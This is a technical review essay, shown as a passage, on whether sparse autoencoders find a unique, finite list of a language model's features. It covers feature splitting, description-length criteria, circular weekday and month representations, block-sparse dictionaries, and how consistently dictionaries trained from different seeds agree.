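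A reader also objected that a small meta-SAE might compress even an ideal dictionary if it could discard rare details with little loss of accuracy. Someone replied in the same discussion that ideal units would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. Researchers could test this by training a meta-SAE on a dictionary for artificial data whose true features are known, and comparing the share of variance it explains with the 55% for GPT-2.

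### Whether "dog" or "greyhound" is simpler

Smith's case against a definitive list starts from concepts instead of experiments. "Dog" could be a compound of all the breeds, even though it looks simple. "Greyhound" could be a concept of its own or a variation on "dog". It isn't clear which of the two is simpler, or whether a network should represent them with separate features. Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts that a network could copy.

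The description of a latent can also depend on what the network is doing. Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The passages where these latents fired most strongly across the whole dataset suggested more specific roles, so someone reading only those passages would have given them narrower labels.

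Smith also objects to the idea that adding more latents brings researchers closer to understanding. Adding them without limit would eventually produce a dictionary with one entry per data point. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) had called such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Smith compares it to Jorge Luis Borges's character Funes, who remembers everything but can't think in abstractions and invents a separate name for every number.

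We can infer little from that limit about the widths people use. Gao and colleagues, who trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, found that most of their quality measures improved with width. One of these was how well the best single latent detected each of 61 labelled properties, such as sentiment or language.

Believers in a finite list can answer the question about dogs. A network may have features for both "dog" and "greyhound", as the atomic theory allows, and which ones it has is a fact about the network that English vocabulary needn't settle. Smith's argument therefore works better against the requirement that every entry be simple than against the existence of a list. Smith has since become more confident, writing in a later review of the essay that its title should have said the strong feature hypothesis "is wrong".

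Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reach a similar position from the philosophy of science. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is uniquely correct. A neuron's firing is a single event at one level and the opening and closing of ion channels at another. Feature splitting seems like a fault only if one assumes that there is a single correct way to divide a network. Williams and colleagues would judge a set of units by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

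The comparison explains why several dictionaries of one network can all be useful, but it doesn't rule out a complete list at some level. An animal has a definite number of cells at any moment, even though an ecologist doesn't need to count them. A network could likewise have a fixed list of fine-grained features alongside many useful coarser descriptions.

### Rules for choosing the level

If researchers have to choose a level of detail, they might at least agree on a rule for doing so. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed accuracy. To describe one input, someone has to list the active latents and their values. If the dictionary has m latents and each value takes B bits, the length is at most about

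L0 × (B + log₂ m)

A wider dictionary usually lowers L0, but each latent takes more bits to specify. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

The rule also counts against a dictionary with an entry for every possible input. For inputs of 128 tokens, specifying the right entry would take about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied 1,999 by the 7 bits for the value. The formula requires adding them, which gives about 2,006. This dictionary's description is still longer than the ordinary one's, but by a much smaller margin. It also reconstructs the activations exactly, while the ordinary dictionary explains 93% of their variance.

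Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the rule on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Wide, sparse dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrow, dense ones had latents for small fragments. An intermediate dictionary gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

The rule also shows when a combined latent is worth adding. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, separate latents take 0.94 bits per input, and adding a latent for the combination raises this to 0.95. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the combined latent lowers the total to 0.69 bits. A sparsity penalty would favour the combined latent in both cases.

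But in the colour-and-shape example, the rule favours the combined latents over the basic ones. If all nine combinations are equally common and every strength is 1, the same calculation gives 5.5 bits for the six basic latents and 4.5 for the nine combined ones. The combinations give a shorter description because colours in that example never occur without shapes. Choosing the level with the shortest description is defensible, but that level may not match how the network represents things.

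*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses a different criterion. It trains a dictionary together with a meta-SAE and penalises latents whose directions the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, this separated "too" meaning "excessively" from "too" meaning "also". The average correlation between latents' firing fell by 7.5%, although the strongest penalty made latents fire together more often. A score for how well the latents matched their written descriptions rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Levinson also grants that "Einstein" may be a good dictionary entry even though it has parts, which is a judgement about usefulness.

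Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose scoring dictionaries by whether their latents form a set of "atomic interpretable units". Latents and concepts should correspond one to one. The dictionary should cover all the concepts, every latent should fire on some input, and only a few latents should fire on any one input. Atomic units only need to be indivisible within the explanation that someone has chosen to give.

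Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 dictionaries. For a sample of latents, a language model described what makes each one fire. A language model then used the description to rank three new examples by how strongly the latent would fire on them. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The rankings were correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, those with the largest average share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. This small difference persisted when Zhang and Wang changed the length of the descriptions and the models that wrote and used them. The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, typically 1.64 times the average number.

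Some of these near-duplicates show why features are hard to count. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In a sample of text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added either direction to the model's activations in places where neither latent would normally fire, the test word "aim" became more likely by a similar amount. They call this pattern feature sharding. The number of units here depends on whether we count by when the latents fire, which gives two, or by their effect on this word, which gives one.

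The scores can't determine the right level of detail either. If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are concepts to explain, some concepts have no latent or share one, and if it has more, some latents are unused or redundant. Researchers need to know the right number of concepts to tell which case applies. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that researchers can infer a true set of concepts for a real model only if the dictionary's width is already close to that number. People must also be able to verify concepts at that level of detail. Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small that more latents don't guarantee finer concepts.

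### Choosing width by task

Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their conclusion applies only to sparse autoencoders, and they think other methods might still find such units. Their experiments used two small language models and dictionaries narrower than those for Claude 3 Sonnet. For now, they advise researchers to try several widths and use whichever works best for the task.

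Their own tests suggest that the best width varies. They used single latents from each GPT-2 dictionary to classify text in eight labelled datasets, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews or identifying a language. The relationship between width and accuracy differed across datasets. In a second test, they removed the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether this impaired a probe for that category but not other probes. Narrower dictionaries generally did better, though not every reduction in width helped. Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with sparsity. Raising L0 made latents harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens but, up to a point, improved the detection of labelled properties.

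The no-list view predicts this kind of variation, but faulty dictionaries could also produce it even if a true list exists. If absorption damages some latents at one width and splitting damages others at another, the best width for a task will depend on which latents the task needs.

The advice is practical when researchers can measure success. Someone who wants to remove a known concept from a model can try eight dictionaries and keep the best. But Leask and colleagues offer no method for predicting the right width in advance, and researchers searching for an unknown goal have no labelled examples for comparing widths. If they find nothing at one width, they can't tell whether another width would have had a latent for it.

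## The view that a network's concepts are not a list of directions

A network could have a definite internal structure that no list of directions describes. People who hold this view agree with those who believe in a finite list that there is a fact about what a network represents, but they doubt that it consists of separate directions, each present with some strength. Their best-known example is the days of the week.

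### Seven days in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They found the days of the week arranged in one circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

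Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *SAE Feature Geometry Is Outside the Superposition Hypothesis* (2024) that a list of features doesn't explain the striking order in their directions. Suppose someone describes a layer by listing 100 million features in plain words, and adds that their directions are random except for being nearly perpendicular. A copy built from this description would put Tuesday no nearer to Monday than to Friday. Giving the exact directions would fix the copy, but Mendel doesn't count that as an explanation, because nobody understands what the positions mean. Researchers might one day add a theory of positions to the list, but Mendel thinks it more likely that a different theory will replace the list, and that clusters such as "blue" and "boats" will turn out to be by-products of a space organised by meaning.

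### How many latents a circle takes

Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent fires on each input. If n latents point in evenly spaced directions, neighbouring directions are 2π/n apart, so the worst-placed input is at an angle of π/n to the nearest direction. Its best reconstruction along that direction leaves an error of sin(π/n).

| Latents | Worst-case angle | Worst squared error |
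|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.146 |
| 16 | 11.3° | 0.038 |
| 32 | 5.6° | 0.010 |

Each doubling of the number of latents eventually cuts the squared error to about a quarter, but no finite number brings it to zero. Reducing the unsquared error to 0.01 takes 315 latents, and reducing it to 0.001 takes 3,142. Splitting would therefore continue indefinitely, even though the network has only one underlying object.

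The result changes if two latents can fire at once. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right then reconstruct every point exactly, because each point is the sum of a horizontal part and a vertical part. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version. If a feature varies in d dimensions and only k latents can fire for it, with k smaller than d, the number of latents needed for an error of ε grows at least in proportion to

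(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

When k = 1, halving the error doubles the number of latents needed for a circle and multiplies the number needed for a six-dimensional feature by 32. Once k reaches d, a fixed set of directions is enough, however small the error.

The training objective may still favour more latents than are needed to reconstruct the input. On average, the four latents have a total strength of 4/π (about 1.27), while a single latent pointing straight at the input needs a strength of only 1. The same paper proves that, under a moderate penalty on total strength, adding another direction within the feature's space lowers the loss even when the existing directions can already reconstruct everything. The proof assumes that the feature fills a whole sphere evenly, and it doesn't cover TopK autoencoders.

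### Common curves and rare features

When a dictionary uses latents to represent a common curve, it has fewer left for rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied how serious this problem could become. They trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, and the loss kept falling gradually until the dictionary had dozens of latents.

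They then worked out the best way to divide N latents among many features. In their model, the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and a feature with n latents has a loss proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and every other feature needed a single latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents were used on the curve.

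This problem may not arise in practice, because these calculations assume that the circle has a constant strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, which for a circle is the four-latent solution above. This is probably because the encoder is so simple. A latent with a firing threshold of 0.49 would respond only within about 11 degrees of its direction at a strength of 0.5, but within 76 degrees at a strength of 2, so it couldn't cover the same narrow slice at every strength. A TopK encoder ranks latents against one another, so it might not have this difficulty.

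Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case, but they leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents on curves. They found few latents with nearly identical directions in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which is some evidence against such waste. They also estimated α from how quickly firing rates fall from common to rare latents. The rates fell with exponents of 0.57 to 0.74, which they took to mean an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these figures would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless case. Absorption and splitting also distort firing rates, so the estimate is weak either way.

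Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how dictionaries represent concepts such as ages, temperatures and colours, whose activations in Llama 3.1 8B form smooth curves and surfaces. Ideally, a small group of latents would fire together all along a curve and reconstruct it. A dictionary could also break the curve into pieces, with a different latent for each. The five types of autoencoder they trained showed a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many overlapping latents covered each curve, and no small group could reconstruct it. To represent calendar years, for example, most dictionaries had some latents that fired on a particular final digit, and so once every ten years, and others that fired on a particular decade.

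The number of latents is therefore a poor guide to the number of underlying objects. Grouping latents with similar directions didn't help, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by whether they fired together or excluded one another. This recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a group about measurement uncertainty in science. They regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

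### Whether the network fills the circle

Splitting can continue endlessly only if the network uses the whole circle. If it uses only seven points, seven latents can reconstruct them all exactly, and an eighth would not improve the reconstruction.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the weekdays behave more like seven points than a ring. They fitted a smooth ring through the days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved a weekday's activation around it in equal steps at an early layer. Activity in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

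Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early or late time shifts a day towards its neighbour, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

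Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, because it mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the days formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

Bhalla and colleagues had reported that the output changed smoothly as they moved from Wednesday to Thursday, but they intervened at layer 19 of 32. Gupta and colleagues found the clearest steps when they intervened in early layers, and smoother changes close to the output, so the choice of layer may explain why the two results differ.

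These results weaken the best-known case for endless splitting, though a list of seven days would still leave out their order. Colours and temperatures could behave differently because they vary continuously, but Gupta and colleagues left such concepts for later work. They also caution that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, so the steps alone can't prove the states are discrete.

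### Dictionaries of subspaces

If some concepts form circles or surfaces, a dictionary could have entries with several dimensions. In a block-sparse featurizer, each entry is a block of directions, and the encoder selects a few blocks for each input. Every direction in a selected block can be active, so one entry can represent a whole circle.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this design on artificial data with 128 known features. Half were straight lines, and the rest were shapes such as circles and helices. With 256 three-dimensional blocks, the average recovery score was 0.77, where 1 means a single block reproduces a feature's contribution perfectly. An ordinary autoencoder of the same size scored 0.36, or up to 0.65 when they grouped its latents after training.

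Some features still split across two blocks, even when there were exactly 128 blocks, one for each feature. Each of the two blocks covered different dimensions of the same shape. When Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed eight active blocks instead of the correct four, every feature split. Sometimes up to three straight-line features instead shared one block because it had room for them. Blocks of mixed sizes didn't solve this, because training didn't match the sizes to the features. The number of entries therefore still depends on the researcher's settings, which now include block size.

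*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a similar design to language models. In Mistral 7B, 77 latents of an ordinary dictionary responded to the names of months, compared with eight groups in the subspace dictionary. One of those groups contained all twelve months arranged in a ring in calendar order. When a prompt called for a month, removing the part of the activation in a month group's subspace cut the probability of a month's name from 86% to 41%, which shows that the model uses information in that subspace.

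Counting remains difficult even with these groups. One six-dimensional group for GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region. We could count it as one feature for time, four features for kinds of time, or six directions. The method cannot automatically find meaningful directions within a group, so groups often had to be inspected by hand.

### What the activations contain and what the network uses

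A dictionary that describes the activations perfectly could still misdescribe the network. In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research argued in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed* that methods such as sparse autoencoders are likely to find features of the activations, which help to explain statistical patterns within a layer, instead of features of the model, which are the variables its computations use. They suggest identifying the model's features by looking for the variables that give the simplest diagram of the whole computation.

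Suppose a network takes two numbers as input and treats them as unrelated, although in the data they always fall on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations, and a dictionary may have many latents for it, but the network does not use the curve.

A dictionary can also miss a direction that the network uses. Ten neurons can approximate x² if the next layer adds their outputs with the right weights. The next layer uses only that weighted sum, which corresponds to one direction in a ten-dimensional space. The activations alone don't distinguish this direction from the others, because the next layer's weights determine it. A large layer might contain tens of thousands of such calculations in overlapping spaces. The Apollo researchers expect that a dictionary would then return many directions that seem related to real tasks but don't match the directions the network uses.

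The activations alone also cannot show whether later layers read the colour and shape in Smith's example separately or respond to "blue square" as a unit.

Several readers of the post disagreed. One pointed out that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes, which would expose patterns that the network ignores. The authors replied that a direction close to the real one could also pass this test. Another reader argued that knowing which human concepts a network represents would be valuable, even if the network combines them differently. For instance, the combined effects of "red square" and "red circle" would reveal the effect of "red". The authors answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, since every feature is some combination of them.

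Another reader recovered the x² direction by analysing gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. This fits the authors' argument, because gradients contain information about later computation. But the authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and noted that they had said only that the approach "may be" doomed. Their examples are mostly hypothetical, and the authors don't measure how much the two kinds of feature differ in a real language model.

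Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has argued that a model's features might not form a dictionary. In his example, a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, with directions for 50 attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read "furry", perhaps to predict allergy problems. The model therefore uses 1,050 variables. But the activation for an elephant can be written either as the elephant direction or as a sum of the elephant's attributes, so adding the elephant direction to the attributes gives twice the activation. Halving all the values corrects the total, but then the dictionary's latents no longer have the values that the circuits read.

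A critic replied that an elephant in this model is just a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the basic units. Bushnaq answered that a circuit for facts about elephants would then need connections to all 50 attributes and would be hard to recognise in a diagram.

This example is compatible with a finite list, since it has exactly 1,050 features, but no method based on reconstructing the activations would return that list. Suppose only one animal appears at a time, with varying strength. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues would then pick out the 1,000 animals and leave out the 50 attributes, even though the model uses both.

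### Knowledge without an entry

Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* to argue that a network may also have knowledge that no feature represents. A number in a spreadsheet cell is represented explicitly, because a particular part of the system stands for it. Tacit knowledge exists only in how the system behaves. A chess player probably pictures the board, but the picture alone can't explain how they choose a move, since they still have to choose one on the imagined board. The explanation must eventually end in a process that produces the choice without using another representation.

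Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind that searches through possible future moves. If a very deep search leads it to prefer one move, that preference results from the whole search, and there may be no single item inside the program that represents the reason. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model, and accepts that networks represent many interesting things explicitly. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of it language models have.

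A complete list of features for such a system could include a knight's square, the estimated value of a position and the program's chosen move. It couldn't include the rule for how knights move if that rule exists only in the way many circuits work together. Making the dictionary wider wouldn't help, because no feature would be missing from the list. Someone would have to study the circuits, or the behaviour of the whole system, to discover the rule.

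Goals could be tacit in the same way. Smith points out that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success. They do this through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal anywhere inside them.

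## Whether separately trained dictionaries find the same features

If a network has one list of features and training finds it, two dictionaries trained separately on the same activations should have the same latents. Researchers can test this by changing only the random seed, which sets a dictionary's starting weights. Published results range from about 1% agreement to 94%, the figure for two of the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained. Much of that spread comes from different criteria for counting two latents as the same.

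### What counts as the same latent

A dictionary's latents come in no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their latents. One method pairs each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose direction is most similar, even if several latents share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice made little difference in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), where both methods gave almost the same set of matched latents.

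It matters far more what the similarity measures. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three kinds: the cosine similarity of the latents' directions, the overlap in when they fire, and the similarity of their effects on the model's output. If h₁ and h₂ are the values of two latents and E is the average over inputs, the overlap is

E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] × E[h₂²])

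It is 1 if the values always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if the latents never fire together.

Comparing latents by direction and by overlap in when they fire can give opposite results. Suppose one dictionary has a "tennis" latent that fires only on Arabic text, and the other has a latent with the same direction that fires only on French text. Their cosine similarity is 1 and their overlap is 0. Two latents with perpendicular directions that always fire together have a cosine similarity of 0 and an overlap of 1. Comparing effects on the output doesn't determine whether two latents are the same feature, because later layers may respond in the same way to two perpendicular directions.

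A threshold on overlap, like one on direction, can miss splitting. If a latent in one dictionary splits into several in the other, all with the original direction, the original's overlap with each part is the square root of that part's share of its energy (average squared value). A part with 49% of the energy has an overlap of 0.7, the usual threshold, so it still counts as a match.

Suvorikova and colleagues trained five dictionaries of 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. With a threshold of 0.7, about 1% of latents had a match by direction and 29–31% had one by overlap, depending on whether the test stories were about family or animals. These dictionaries are far smaller than those used in practice, but the comparison isolates the effect of the measure because nothing else changed.

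Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that the share of latents that match depends heavily on the criterion. They compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data, matching latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. Between Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens, the two matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also had cosine similarities above 0.7. With 50 million tokens instead of 5 million, the figures were 83% and 29%. Agreement between the two matchings is too loose a criterion on its own, because it paired a latent for cancer and medical research with one for mathematical expressions and code.

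A graded measure avoids the threshold. Suvorikova and colleagues distribute each latent's energy among the latents of the other dictionary, with a penalty that rises as overlap falls, and look for the distribution with the lowest total penalty. One latent in each of two TinyStories dictionaries fires on "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigns 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this fills only 55% of the second's capacity. The first latent is therefore roughly a part of the second, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

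### The same data with different seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) drew attention to how much separately trained dictionaries can differ. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

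Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its firing with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary fired on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Any single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine dictionaries, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. The unmatched share fell as more dictionaries were compared, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so adding more seeds may never produce a match for every latent.

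Agreement rose with longer training and fell with wider dictionaries and higher k. Since a higher k reduces absorption, absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 seeds to measure how reliably each latent reappears across training runs. Their dictionaries had 16,384 latents and were trained on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In the main TopK setting, with k at 64, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all runs or hardly any. The table compares types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent.

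| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

The ReLU dictionaries agree with each other most, but their reconstructions are the least accurate. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement among ReLU dictionaries. This helps explain the 94% that Leask and colleagues reported, since their dictionaries used ReLU and were much narrower. Training TopK dictionaries for longer reduced the share of latents that almost never reappear, but the share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

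Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Position*. On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries had one of the highest agreement scores, at 0.80, and ordinary ReLU dictionaries scored lower. The score is the average cosine similarity across the best one-to-one pairing of latents, so 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents match. They chose the settings that gave each type its best agreement. The ReLU dictionaries had many latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered their average. Which type of autoencoder is most consistent therefore depends on the settings and the measure, and any claim about it should specify both.

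Dictionaries trained from different seeds may disagree because many dictionaries are equally good, in which case no list is unique, or because training fails to reach a single best dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues proved that dictionaries converge as the amount of training data grows, but they assumed that training approaches the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same directions. The second assumption is itself in dispute. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training, which can get stuck in the loss's many local minima.

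### What dictionaries with random parts can score

Training often gets stuck on artificial data with a known list of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time, and gave each dictionary the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, recovered only three features but still explained about 67% of the variance.

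When the features ranged from common to very rare, as they do in language, TopK recovered 43% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a third alternative recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Both experiments had a definitive list of features, so a dictionary's failure to find such a list is weak evidence that none exists.

The same experiments show that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right latents. Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether other standard scores are better at detecting the right latents, using real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They trained one version of the dictionary with its decoder frozen at random values and another with its encoder frozen at random values. In a third, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

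| Measure | Partly random dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of latents' descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a labelled concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A high score on these tests therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the network's own directions. The results also don't show that trained directions are arbitrary, because even a partly random dictionary learns something from the data, and in the third version a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees.

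The third version also suggests why latents trained from different seeds could fail to match. Korznikov and colleagues found that in ordinary training the loss levels off early, while the directions are still close to where they started. Suppose two latents from different runs start in unrelated random directions, and each moves as far as the third version allows towards the same feature. Each ends up as 0.8 of its own starting direction plus 0.6 of the feature's direction. The cosine similarity between them is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a threshold of 0.7 would count them as different, although both had learned the same feature. This can't describe all latents, because about half of those in the main GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run, despite independent starting points.

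Another control randomises the language model and trains the dictionary as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They had a language model describe what each latent fired on, then tested whether the description could be used to identify those tokens. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did noticeably worse in the smallest. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

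Latents in a random network can get accurate descriptions because even a random network turns the word "tennis" into a consistent pattern, which a latent can detect. A good description therefore shows that a latent tracks something in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it. The latents in the random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. The good descriptions in random models don't imply that the more abstract latents of trained models are artefacts.

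Agreement between seeds can help distinguish a trained network from a randomly initialised one, even when good descriptions can't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, a much smaller share of latents reappeared in nearly every run than with the trained model, although many latents still had good descriptions. Dictionary training therefore doesn't produce stable latents from just any activations, and the stable ones in the trained GPT-2 must depend partly on what the model learned. They could still be compounds, or patterns in the activations that the model never uses.

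### When training forces agreement

Two dictionaries are more likely to agree if their training starts from the same random numbers. Google's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection, so a match between two of those dictionaries may be partly due to the shared seed. The dictionaries compared by Ghosh and colleagues may also have shared a starting point. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the feature occupies the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently.

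Dictionaries can also agree because of the method used to find them. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, but few people think those directions are a network's features. If a constraint guarantees that dictionaries will agree, their agreement shows only that the constraint is strong enough to select one dictionary.

Song and colleagues have concerns about several methods for making dictionaries more stable. Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues developed for vision models in 2025, anchor each direction to typical examples computed from the data. Song and colleagues suspect that this makes the dictionary less able to represent the activations. Another method trains two dictionaries side by side and pushes them to align, which they think reduces the instability without addressing its cause.

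*C²R* (2026) adds a consistency penalty across samples during training. Its scores for absorption and for redundancy among latents barely varied across five seeds on Gemma 2 2B. This shows that the method works reliably, but dictionaries with equal scores can still have different latents.

Agreement between dictionaries means more when they weren't trained to agree. Gerasimov and colleagues came closest to using this kind of agreement to build a dictionary. They pooled latents from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that had reappeared most often and briefly trained a new dictionary from them. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, so at least in this setting, favouring stable latents made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the extra training moved some latents towards directions that reappear less often. Better reconstruction seems to require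 some of these unstable directions, so a dictionary that excluded them all might miss something real.

### Which latents the runs disagree about

Peng and colleagues suggest how dictionaries trained from different seeds could disagree even if the network has a definitive list of features. In their atomic theory, a dictionary recovers the most common features first, so separate runs should agree on common features and differ on the rest. Song and colleagues' results for TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M fit this prediction well.

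| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

In GPT-2, too, unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make up for the difference in firing rates. Many unstable latents respond to fragments of words. The term "substring" appears in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

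But firing on 0.18% of tokens means firing 1,800 times per million, which is not rare. A few very active latents may raise that average, but other results also point to disagreement among common latents. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fire most often appeared in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, yet many unshared latents fired more often than typical shared ones. In three small language models, Suvorikova and colleagues ranked latents by energy. The weakest latents, which together had 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between two dictionaries. The strongest, with half the energy, still accounted for 16–29%. That strongest group had at most 16 latents, which often fired on punctuation and function words.

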